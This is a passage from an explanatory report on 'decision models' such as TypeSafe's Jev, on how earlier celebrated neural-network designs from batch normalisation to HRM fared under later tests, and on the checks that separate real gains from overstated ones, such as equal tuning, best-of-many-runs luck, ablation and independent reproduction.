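So far the clearest winners are TypeSafe's shareholders, on paper, and its customers, in cash. A company that moves work from an ordinary model at 41 cents per million tokens to Jev at 4.2 cents saves about 90%, assuming the same number of tokens. For every $1 million its customers save in this way, TypeSafe earns about $114,000. TypeSafe says it has already saved customers "millions of dollars", which at that ratio would mean revenue in the hundreds of thousands. (Customers who replaced more expensive models would have saved more per dollar paid, so the revenue could be lower still.)

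A speed advantage is hard to keep. TypeSafe gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev, and OpenAI's figure of 150 milliseconds falls within that range. When delays are this short, much of the time is spent sending the request to the data centre and back. TypeSafe ran its service from the American West Coast at launch, while OpenAI has since added processing in the United States and Europe and extra capacity in Asia.

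Calibration looks more promising, because a company that trains only for that might do it better than one selling a general model. But customers can improve the probabilities themselves with a few labelled examples, as Islam did with Jev, and the same method works on a cheaper or free model.

Data could be worth more, because if customers told TypeSafe which decisions turned out to be wrong, it would have a collection of real business decisions with known outcomes that nobody can download. But the outcome data belongs to the customers. For example, the help-desk company's records show which team should have received the Stripe ticket, and the company may not want to share them with a supplier. Microsoft and OpenAI can also ask more customers for the same kind of data.

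The remaining advantage is the brand, which is unusually strong for a product this new. Researchers write about "Jev-style" models, the leaderboard has Jev's name on it, and Willison called OpenAI's product "Jev-style". A brand gets a company onto the list of suppliers that a customer tests, but whether the customer stays depends on the test, where an ordinary open model has done about as well.

TypeSafe now has $870 million and could use it to train its own backbone. Jev's lead on knowledge-heavy questions probably came from its pre-training, the most expensive part of the product to copy.

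### Decision engines, decision intelligence and decision models

Companies have long used the word "decision" to sell software. Microsoft launched Bing in 2009 as a "decision engine" to distinguish it from Google's search engine. Bing grouped its results to help with tasks such as buying a product, planning a trip or finding a local business, but it was still a search engine, and the phrase faded.

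"Decision intelligence" came next, as a name for software that combines data analysis, predictions and business rules to recommend or automate a choice. Gartner listed it among its top technology trends for 2022, and companies such as Quantexa and Aera Technology sell products under the name. The term "decision model" was also in use. In 2015 the Object Management Group, which sets software standards, published Decision Model and Notation, a standard in which a decision model is a set of diagrams and tables where people write down the rules for a decision, such as who qualifies for a loan. These models need not contain any machine learning.

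TypeSafe chose the name "System One model". The name implies a comparison with human intuition, the sort of claim McDermott warned about, and does not describe what the product returns. The designer Maggie Appleton proposed "decision model" within days of the launch, and Willison agreed because the name helped him see where Jev would be useful. Vercel called Jev a "probabilistic decision model" three days after the launch. OpenAI chose "Decisions", and Microsoft described decision models as "an important new category in AI" in its announcement. Researchers have used both names, and some have written "Jev-style" instead.

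By October, TypeSafe's competitors were selling under a label that TypeSafe had not chosen. The label is clearer than TypeSafe's own, but it slightly overstates what the models do, because Jev and its rivals return probabilities and a developer decides what happens to a ticket by choosing the cut-off.

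## What became of earlier deep-learning components announced as breakthroughs?

Decision models went on sale in September 2026, so nobody can know yet whether developers will still treat them as a separate kind of model in five years. Older ideas have had time to succeed or fail. Researchers announced the six neural-network components or designs below with strong results between 2015 and 2025, and somebody later tested each one by running a fairer comparison or removing its parts one at a time.

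### Batch normalisation

Deep networks used to be slow and delicate to train. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added a small calculation between the layers, which works like this for each unit:

1. Take the unit's outputs for a small batch of training images, say 2, 4, 6 and 8.
2. Subtract their mean (5) and divide by their standard deviation (about 2.24), which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.
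3. Multiply the results by one learned number and add another, so that the network can undo the change if that helps.

With batch normalization, the best ImageNet network of the time matched its previous accuracy in 7% of the training steps, then exceeded it. Batch normalization alone cut the number of steps by more than half. The rest of the gain came from other changes, such as a learning rate five times higher, which would have made training unstable without batch normalization.

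Ioffe and Szegedy, both at Google, also proposed an explanation for why batch normalisation worked. During training, a layer's inputs keep shifting because the layers before it are changing too. They called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that normalisation reduces it. Other researchers soon took the explanation as fact. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) introduced a method to remove internal covariate shift, and credited batch normalisation's "significant performance jump" to reducing that shift.

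In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation that batch normalisation works by reducing shifts in each layer's inputs. They added random noise after each normalisation step, with a different mean and spread every time, so that the next layer's inputs shifted more than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one, and much better than the one without normalisation. They proposed instead that the method makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, so that larger steps are safe, and they proved this smoothing effect under certain conditions. The proof doesn't show that smoothing causes the whole gain, but other ways of normalising also smooth the error and speed up training.

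Batch normalisation is still common in convolutional networks. Language models mostly normalise each token's values separately instead, partly because batch normalisation depends on the batch. If a batch contains only one example, for instance, subtracting the mean leaves zero. People who only wanted faster training were not harmed by believing the wrong explanation of why batch normalisation works, but researchers who designed new methods around that explanation were trying to solve the wrong problem.

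### Capsule networks

A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, grouped units into "capsules", each of which outputs a list of numbers (a vector). The vector's length stands for the probability that some object or part is in the image, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and tilt. A "squashing" formula keeps the length $\|v\|$ below 1:

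$$\|v\| = \frac{\|s\|^2}{1+\|s\|^2}$$

A raw vector $s$ of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, and one of length 3 shrinks to 0.9.

A capsule that has detected a mouth then predicts where the face should be, and so does one that has detected a nose. If the predictions agree, the network strengthens both capsules' connections to the face capsule and weakens their connections to other capsules. The network repeats this procedure, called routing by agreement, three times for every image.

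The network misclassified 0.25% of the MNIST digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional baseline with more than four times as many parameters. On pairs of overlapping digits, its error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for the baseline. After training only on upright digits, it correctly classified 79% of the rotated and skewed digits in the affNIST test, compared with 66% for the baseline.

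Hinton was already the best-known researcher in deep learning. AIwire's *AI's Cool New Thing* (2017) reported a "buzz" within a month and said that capsules might radically reduce the data and computing that deep learning needs. O'Reilly's *Introducing capsule networks* called them a "hot new neural net architecture" that might have a profound impact. Sabour and colleagues were much more cautious, writing that the approach probably needed many more small insights before it could beat a highly developed technology. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven of their capsule networks had a combined error rate of 10.6%, about the same as standard convolutional networks when researchers first tried them on it. By 2017 good convolutional networks had error rates below 4%.

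#### A better baseline

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, found that the 2017 baseline was weak. It lacked global average pooling, a routine step that averages each detector's response over the whole image, so that the position of a shape matters less. They built a small convolutional network with that step and used the same early layers as the capsule network:

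| Network | Parameters | Upright digits | Rotated and skewed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 35.4 million | 99.22% | 66% |
| Capsule network | 13.5 million | 99.23% | 79% |
| Capsule network without routing | 13.5 million | 99.22% | 81.8% |
| Convolutional network with average pooling | 5.3 million | 99.22% | 94.1% |

The capsule network performed better without routing, the part with the most interesting theory. Its original 13-point lead also came partly from detector size, because it used nine-by-nine-pixel patches and the baseline used five-by-five. When both used five-by-five patches, the lead was about 4 points.

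In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tried 121 designs and did not find the "parse-tree" that routing should build, in which parts connect to different wholes depending on the image. In one network with 16 capsules per layer, a typical capsule in the middle layers sent its output to fewer than two others, almost regardless of the image. By the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 were ever active. The best capsule model they cite reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best networks of other kinds reached 90% and 91%. Those networks were far larger and had more training data, so the difference in design explains only part of the gap, but no capsule model had come near them.

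#### Poor fit to the hardware

Capsules also ran badly on the available chips, as Barham and Isard (2019) found in their own capsule research and described in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*. Software for graphics chips relies on a small set of calculations that engineers have tuned by hand, and capsule voting isn't one of them. The easiest workaround, rebuilding it from standard operations, copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than necessary. This is an example of Hooker's hardware lottery, and the chips may explain some of the failure to scale. They can't explain the affNIST results, because those networks were small enough to train either way.

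Research on capsules continues on a small scale. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves a mathematical property of the routing procedure. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) says that capsules still hold the best results on toy datasets with unfamiliar viewpoints, although Gu and colleagues' simple network is a counterexample on one of these datasets.

### The Transformer

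Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" in June 2017, four months before the capsule paper. Until then, translation systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Researchers had already added attention to these networks, and the Transformer kept it while removing the recurrence.

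To process the word "it" in "The pump failed because it overheated", the network compares "it" with the other words and gives each a score. Suppose "pump" scores 2, "failed" scores 1 and "because" scores 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the network adds that mixture of information to its representation of "it". In matrix form, where each token has a query $Q$ (what it is looking for), a key $K$ (what it offers) and a value $V$ (the information it passes on),

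$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

and $d$ is the length of the keys. During training, a chip can do this for every word at once, whereas a recurrent network has to wait for the previous word.

The original claim for the Transformer was about translation. It scored 28.4 from English to German on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. That was more than 2 points above the previous best, even counting combinations of several models. Training the largest version took three and a half days on eight graphics chips, a small fraction of what the best earlier systems had needed.

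The Transformer's lead over recurrent networks shrank when both used similar techniques. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Mia Xu Chen and colleagues at Google added several of the Transformer's training and design techniques to a recurrent network, which then scored slightly higher than the Transformer on the same translation tasks. Someone who saw only that experiment might have dismissed the Transformer.

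The Transformer's main advantage became clear in other teams' work. OpenAI used the design for the first GPT in June 2018, and another Google team used it for BERT that October. Both teams pre-trained their models on large amounts of text, which the Transformer could process quickly because it suited the chips used for training. In 2020, Google researchers applied it to images by treating small patches of a picture as words. DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, around attention, the Transformer's central mechanism.

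The evidence is more mixed for images than for text. The 2020 Vision Transformer was a few points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet, but overtook them after pre-training on much larger collections. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Zhuang Liu and colleagues retrained an old convolutional network, ResNet-50, with the recipe used for image Transformers. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% without any design changes. When they also modernised the design, accuracy reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a Transformer that needed the same amount of computation.

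The Transformer has lasted mainly because many independent groups could use it for new tasks and keep improving the results by adding data and computing power. In 2026 it is still the basis of nearly all leading language models, and researchers often use Transformer layers in its supposed rivals.

### Mamba and state-space models

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with all the earlier ones, which means about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000. A state-space model only updates a summary of the text once per token, so 100 times as much text takes 100 times as much work instead of 10,000 times.

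Earlier models of this kind did poorly on text. Albert Gu and Tri Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the update depend on the token. With a summary of a single number $h$, a simplified version of the rule is

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ represents the new token. The network calculates $a_t$ and $b_t$ afresh each time. If $a_t$ is 0.99, it keeps almost everything it has stored, and if $a_t$ is 0.1, it forgets most of it. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) calls this the selectivity mechanism. An earlier state-space model would use the same $a$ for a comma as for a name.

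Gu and Dao claimed that Mamba matched the modelling power of Transformers with computation that grows only in proportion to sequence length. They also claimed that its performance on real data improved as sequences grew to as many as a million steps. Their language model with 3 billion parameters beat Transformers of its size and matched some twice as large. Many researchers discussed Mamba as a possible replacement for attention, although ICLR, a leading conference, rejected the paper.

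In the largest early controlled test, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained Mamba models and a Transformer with 8 billion parameters each on the same data. The Mamba models matched the Transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy exact details from earlier in the text, such as one number from a long phone book. This weakness would be expected because Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and has to discard details before it is clear which ones will matter. A hybrid model, in which only 7% of the layers used attention, beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks.

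Building such a hybrid is simple. The models in *CHASE* (2026), for instance, keep most of their Mamba-2 layers (Mamba's successor) and replace a few with attention. *RT-SEMamba* (2026) tested a single replacement in a system that removes noise from speech. It raised a five-layer Mamba model's score on PESQ, a speech quality scale, from 3.27 to 3.32, the same as an eight-layer model without attention. The same replacement in a three-layer model changed almost nothing. The researchers still chose the eight-layer Mamba model as the teacher for distillation, because a model with attention would have had to store past sound as well as Mamba's summary of it.

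By 2026 the hybrid had become a standard design. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites three Nvidia model reports with "Hybrid Mamba-Transformer" in their titles, and *HydraHead* (2026) cites a larger one, Nemotron 3 Super. Gu and Dao's efficiency claim has held up well, but attention has not become unnecessary, except in uses such as live speech, where a small, constant memory matters more than perfect recall.

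### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In an ordinary fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection multiplies its input by one learned number, and each unit applies a fixed curve to the sum. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on every connection, and its units only add up their inputs. It is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, whose theorem from the 1950s says that any continuous function of several variables can be built from additions and functions of one variable.

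Ziming Liu, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) in April 2024 as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is part of nearly every modern neural network. In one of their examples, solving a differential equation, a KAN with about 100 parameters was 100 times more accurate than an MLP with about 10,000. They reported that KANs usually trained about ten times more slowly than MLPs. Thousands of developers bookmarked the code within days.

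Comparing networks of the same width favours KANs, because each connection has a learned curve in a KAN but a single weight in an MLP, and a curve takes more numbers to describe. The curve is typically a spline, made of short pieces joined smoothly. A spline with five intervals and cubic pieces needs 5 + 3 = 8 numbers, so a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights in an MLP and at least 80,000 parameters in a KAN.

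*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs and MLPs that had either the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. KANs were better only at representing symbolic formulas, such as equations from physics. MLPs were generally better in computer vision, language, audio and ordinary machine-learning tasks. When Yu and colleagues put spline curves in the MLP's units, it equalled or beat the KAN on formulas too. The gain therefore came from the splines, which did not have to be on the connections.

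Later tests gave mixed results. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that KANs had higher accuracy on 9 of 12 datasets of structured records. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found the MLP slightly but consistently better, although the best KAN was much smaller and faster to train. When the researchers shrank the MLP to a similar size, the choice between the two became less clear.

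*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) suggests why such studies disagree. On a physics problem where lower energy is better, the KAN's energy was 0.0009 lower than that of an MLP with default settings. Against an MLP with a different activation function and a tuned learning rate, the difference was under 0.0001, and which network was ahead depended on whether the researchers gave them equal passes through the data or equal time. The study still recommends KANs as the safer default for that problem, because they reached a good answer more often at equal passes. KANs are still used in scientific computing but have not replaced MLPs in language models. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) surveys their scientific uses, from forecasting satellite traffic to modelling the behaviour of sand under load.

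### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are hard for systems that depend on familiar patterns. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues reported that their 27-million-parameter model, HRM, solved 40.3% of the puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. They said they had trained it from scratch on about 1,000 examples. HRM also solved very difficult Sudoku puzzles and large mazes on which reasoning models scored zero.

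The group, mostly at the start-up Sapient Intelligence, based the design on the brain, where some regions work slowly and others quickly:

1. A fast module updates its internal state twice.
2. A slow module reads the result and updates its own state once.
3. The two repeat this, and the model produces a draft answer.
4. The model feeds its state back in and starts again, up to 16 times.

HRM writes no chain of thought, so "reasoning" here means repeated internal calculation, not the training method behind o1. The paper compares its two modules to slow theta waves and fast gamma waves, but according to a footnote, the modules don't correspond to particular brain rhythms.

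Posts about HRM on X drew more than 4 million views. On 6 August, Bordoloi (2025) wrote in *100x faster AI reasoning with fewer parameters* that HRM "threatens to change AI forever". Nine days later, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025).

On hidden puzzles HRM scored 32%, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time:

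| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size | Accuracy within about 5 points |
| Train with one round of refinement (step 4) instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Train with up to eight passes instead of one | Accuracy doubles |
| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | About 4% below the maximum |
| Train only on the puzzles in the test | 31% instead of 41% |

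The brain-inspired hierarchy in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) contributed little. Even that small gain may come partly from extra computation, since HRM used more than the Transformer it was compared with, which nobody had tuned. Most of the performance came from the refinement loop and the altered copies of the puzzles (rotations, reflections and swapped colours). The figure of "about 1,000 examples" counts only the 960 original puzzles, not the 1,000 copies of each.

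The last row in the table affects the comparison with o3-mini. HRM trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will be tested on, and learns a label for each puzzle. The test answers aren't in its training data, so this isn't cheating, but o3-mini got the example pairs only in its prompt. HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on.

#### A smaller model without the brain

In *Less is More* (October 2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters. She complained that HRM's paper had no ablation table and relied so much on biology that it was hard to tell which parts helped. She reinterpreted HRM's two internal states without biology, with one holding the current draft answer and the other the working notes.

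TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. On the Sudoku test it scored 87%, compared with 55% for HRM. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered TRM's Sudoku score to 82.4%. Restoring HRM's training shortcut, which traces errors back through only the last two steps, caused the largest drop, to 56.5%. Sapient had justified the shortcut with a theorem that applies once the internal states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's states were still far from settled.

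Her results correct ARC Prize's in one respect by showing that repeated calculation inside each pass, which added little to HRM, can add a lot when training takes all of it into account.

Later tests of TRM found familiar limits. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a released version that scores 40% when it takes a majority vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. On a single copy it scored 29.25%. Replacing each puzzle's label with a blank or random one cut the score to zero. Stopping after the first of its four rounds of refinement cost only about 2 points, which agrees with ARC Prize's finding that the refinement matters more in training than in use. (ARC Prize had found that voting mattered little for HRM, but it compared larger and smaller votes and a different model.)

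Researchers still build on HRM's central idea, though its original explanation has not held up. ARC Prize gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a "growing family" of successors. For example, *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) rebuilds TRM with the mixture of layers that Nvidia uses. These models are still applied mainly to puzzles. In late 2025 they scored only in the single or low double digits on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), and *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses 1,000 altered copies and trains on the example pairs. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM tends to stop at the first stable state it reaches, even if it encodes a wrong solution, and that fixing this improved its scores.

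### What could early observers have known?

The outcomes don't line up with the fame of the authors or the appeal of the idea:

| Component | Best-known author | Main explanation | Months until the test described above | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Known within the field | Steadier inputs to each layer | 39 | The faster training |
| Capsule networks | Geoffrey Hinton | Human vision | 41 | Very little outside small datasets |
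| Transformer | Known within the field | Attention without recurrence | 10 | Nearly everything |
| Mamba | Known within the field | A selective memory | 6 | The efficiency, usually beside attention |
| KAN | Max Tegmark | A mathematical theorem | 3 | An advantage on formulas |
| HRM | Little known | Rhythms of the brain | 2 | The refinement loop |

These six cases were picked because they turned out differently, so they can supply counterexamples but not a success rate. Hinton co-authored both the capsule work and AlexNet, so an eminent author is neither a guarantee of success nor a warning sign. An eminent author mostly affects who pays attention. VentureBeat's *ai capsule system classifies digits with state of the art accuracy*, which covered a later capsule model, mentioned Hinton's Turing Award, though he won it for other work. Convolutional networks drew on research into the visual cortex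 and succeeded, while capsules and HRM also borrowed from the brain but kept little of what they had borrowed.

Press coverage was no better a guide to which components researchers would adopt. Capsules and the Transformer came from the same company in the same year, and capsules, which researchers seldom use, got the more excited headlines. Analytics India Magazine draws the same contrast. Coverage can also add claims that the research doesn't support. AIwire hoped that capsules would reduce computing, but in the 2017 paper Sabour and colleagues had deliberately given the baseline about the same amount of computation as their own network.

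Much of the useful evidence was public at the time. The capsule paper included the CIFAR-10 result, and seven months later *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) reported that routing was too slow for ImageNet. An engineer who knew ordinary image networks could have noticed that the capsule baseline lacked average pooling, though nobody published the full comparison for more than three years. A reader of the KAN paper could have counted the parameters per connection, and HRM's code showed its reliance on puzzle labels.

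Nobody could have known from the 2017 translation results that the Transformer would work for proteins, and the 2018 comparison with a recurrent network suggested the opposite. An observer could have noticed that the Transformer trained quickly on existing chips, which made further experiments quicker to run, but many designs that train quickly never prove useful. In late 2017 it was probably sensible to expect a lot from it in translation and wait for results in other areas, which arrived within about a year.

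Researchers tested the recent components much sooner than the older ones. Public code, cheaper computing and many interested researchers probably all helped, although the older ideas also went untested until someone doubted them. People who used batch normalisation could see that it worked, so they had little reason to question the explanation.

Sapient's next model gives observers a better start. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, applied the two-module design to language and trained a model with 1 billion parameters for about $1,500. The Chinese outlet behind 量子位's *HuggingFace CEO力荐，Bengio团队也押注* (2026) reported that the chief executive of Hugging Face had recommended it. This time the paper has an ablation table. All these versions used the same amount of training computation, and the scores come from MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge:

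| Training | Ordinary Transformer | HRM design |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every token of question-and-answer pairs | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Predict only the answers | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Also let the model read each question in both directions | 53.2% | 60.7% |

The HRM design adds 3 to 8 points, depending on the training, while the changes to training add 13 to 17. A larger ordinary Transformer trained with about the same computation scored 56.7%, 4 points below the new design. Training on question-and-answer pairs also prepares a model for question-based tests, so comparing it with models trained on ordinary text overstates its advantage. Sapient ran these experiments itself, but it has released the code and weights, so other laboratories can repeat them.

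## Which tests separate a real gain from a well-marketed one?

Repeating one laboratory's experiments checks one claim. Since 2017 several groups have instead taken a whole family of methods, retrained all of them under the same conditions and compared the results with what the original papers reported. Most of the gains shrank, and the reasons suggest six questions to ask about any new technique:

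1. Did the older method get the same backbone, data and tuning?
2. Does the gain disappear when someone removes the part that the technique is named after?
3. Can an independent group reproduce it?
4. Did someone other than the seller choose the test?
5. Does the gain last as backbones improve?
6. What does the technique cost once everything is counted?

### Equal tuning

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for recurrent language models, the usual type before the Transformer. One was the LSTM, which dates from 1997. The other two, recurrent highway networks (RHN) and NAS, a design found by computer search, were much newer, and their inventors had reported better scores. Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same automatic program, which adjusted settings such as the learning rate.

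They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average penalty per word. A perplexity of 60 means that a model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. These are the scores on a standard collection of news text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters:

| Design | Earlier published score | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
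| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |

The oldest design moved from last place to first. Better tuning improved it by 10.7 points and the RHN by only 3.2, probably because the RHN's inventors had already tuned it carefully. Melis and colleagues consider this nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model, so a comparison can be unfair without anyone being dishonest.

Reusing old settings also distorts comparisons. On Wikipedia text, an LSTM scored 76.3 with the settings that suited the news text and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikipedia (lower is better). A tuned RHN scored 75.6, so it would have looked slightly better than the LSTM with the old settings.

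*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) reported a similar result for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes. It compared seven variants with the same architecture and the same tuning budget. Most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. The best-looking variant could change with the size of the budget, so a company with more chips can make its own variant look better without improving it.

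The most extreme case is metric learning, which trains a network to place images of the same thing close together, as in visual search. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the "contrastive loss", a method from 2006. Some had given the new method a stronger backbone network than the old one. Many had also copied low scores for the old methods from earlier papers instead of running them. With the same backbone and careful tuning, the 2006 method was level with the best newer ones at matching photographs of birds (68%). After thirteen years of work, the leading methods were only 3 to 4 points ahead of it on cars and on products from online shops.

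The same check works on decision models. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) compared Clef and Clef-flash with their backbones, the Qwen models they were built on, using the backbones' scores for the same options. Clef-flash did better than its backbone on 14 of 20 medical tasks and worse on 5, while Clef did better on 12 and worse on 7. Either split could be due to chance. Of the 16 advantages that were clear on a single task, 5 vanished or reversed once the researchers corrected the backbone's tendency to favour certain options.

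Comparing methods under identical conditions can also be unfair. In experiments by Musgrave and colleagues, the FastAP method lagged behind the others when the network trained on 32 images at a time but caught up when it trained on 256.

### Luck

A company can also create a gain by running its own method more often. Suppose that an old method and a new one are equally good and both average 80% on a test, but that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher runs the old method once, runs the new one 20 times and reports the best run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the best of $n$ runs is less than $x$ points above the average is

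$$P(\text{best} < x) = \Phi(x)^n$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single run is below that level. For 20 runs, this is about one half when $x$ is 1.8, and the average lead of the best run is 1.9 points:

| Runs of the new method | Average lead of the best run | Chance that it beats one run of the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 0.6 points | 67% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 83% |
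| 20 | 1.9 points | 95% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 99% |

The last column follows because all 21 runs are equally likely to have the highest score, so the old method's single run wins only one time in 21. If the researcher then runs the winning version again, its expected score is 80%.

In practice the 20 runs are usually different versions, and some really are better than others. If their true quality varies as much as their luck does, the best of 20 will appear about 2.6 points better than average but actually be about 1.3 points better. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this overestimate the "winner's curse".

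Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented something close to it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. They identified 27 versions of Meta's models in private tests before the release of Llama 4, and the rules let a company publish only the scores it liked. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they disclose.)

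Decision-model researchers have the same problem. Of the 27 evaluations that Tang and Zheng reviewed, 12 gave no confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results. In at least seven, the researchers made choices about the design, the measure or the cut-off after seeing results. One group redesigned its inputs repeatedly, and the correlation it reported rose from 0.576 to 0.797.

### The part in the name

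In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt use Melis and colleagues' result as one of their main examples of a gain that researchers had credited to the wrong cause. They also object to "suggestive definitions" such as "thought vectors", "curiosity" and "consciousness prior", which closely resemble McDermott's wishful mnemonics. Once such a term is established, later authors mislead people by repeating it or confuse them by replacing it.

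A name can also make an easy test sound hard. "Reading comprehension" used to be a grand challenge for AI and became the name for scoring well on particular datasets. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of one of these, built from news articles, in which a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and only 2% required several sentences. (Most of the rest were ambiguous or contained errors.)

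Someone evaluating a "Focus Layer" should ask for the score without it, and someone evaluating a reasoning model should ask how the ordinary model does when allowed to write as much text. These comparisons can still mislead, because some parts help only when combined with others. Repeated calculation, for example, added little to HRM until Jolicoeur-Martineau changed the training.

### Independent reproduction

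Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed Transformer improvements in one codebase at Google and trained each with the same data and settings, in models of roughly 223 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were usually small changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. A gain that appears only in its inventors' software might come from undocumented details.

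Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code. Six replied, and all six said it was correct. The researchers also tested 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer to try to improve on its first result. Only two did, and the better one still had a higher error than the ordinary Transformer.

The audit also found some small changes that helped. Two of them, an activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation, are now part of the standard design behind Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used that design as the baseline when they repeated the audit at Tencent with 19 newer changes, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*. Their models had 1.2 billion parameters, and they scored them by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

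Three runs of the unchanged baseline averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six changes scored well above that range, but 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold give a 62% chance that at least one useless change will pass. Dividing the threshold by 19 left two changes. The better one, Softpick, added 0.9 points. It sets an attention weight to exactly zero when the weight is below average.

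Zhao and colleagues did not tune any method separately, so a technique that needs unusual settings was at a disadvantage. Their version of HyperConnections, which failed in their tests, also left out part of the original design because their shared code didn't support it. A failed reproduction is therefore weaker evidence when the researchers had to simplify the method.

### Who chose the test

Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric-learning papers had no separate data for choosing settings. Researchers instead checked accuracy on the test images throughout training and reported the highest figure. This is another case of reporting the best of many results, and it makes a public test nearly as unreliable as one the seller wrote.

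A method can also suit one test too well. The computer search behind NAS picked designs by their scores on the news text. After equal tuning, NAS trailed the LSTM by 1.4 points on that text and by 3.9 points on Wikipedia.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of data. Sigmoid attention, one of the changes Zhao and colleagues tested, raised next-token prediction error by only 2.4% but lowered the model's average on the 12 benchmarks by 16 points. Announcing only the first figure would have made the change look nearly harmless.

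For decision models, *SO-Arena* (2026) provides an outside test of 21 models. Two ordinary language models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, scored higher overall than every decision model, and the best decision models trailed Luna by about ten points. The open-weight decision models answered within 0.3 seconds, tens of times faster than the two language models.

Outside tests have their own biases. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena. In their experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks.

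### Better backbones

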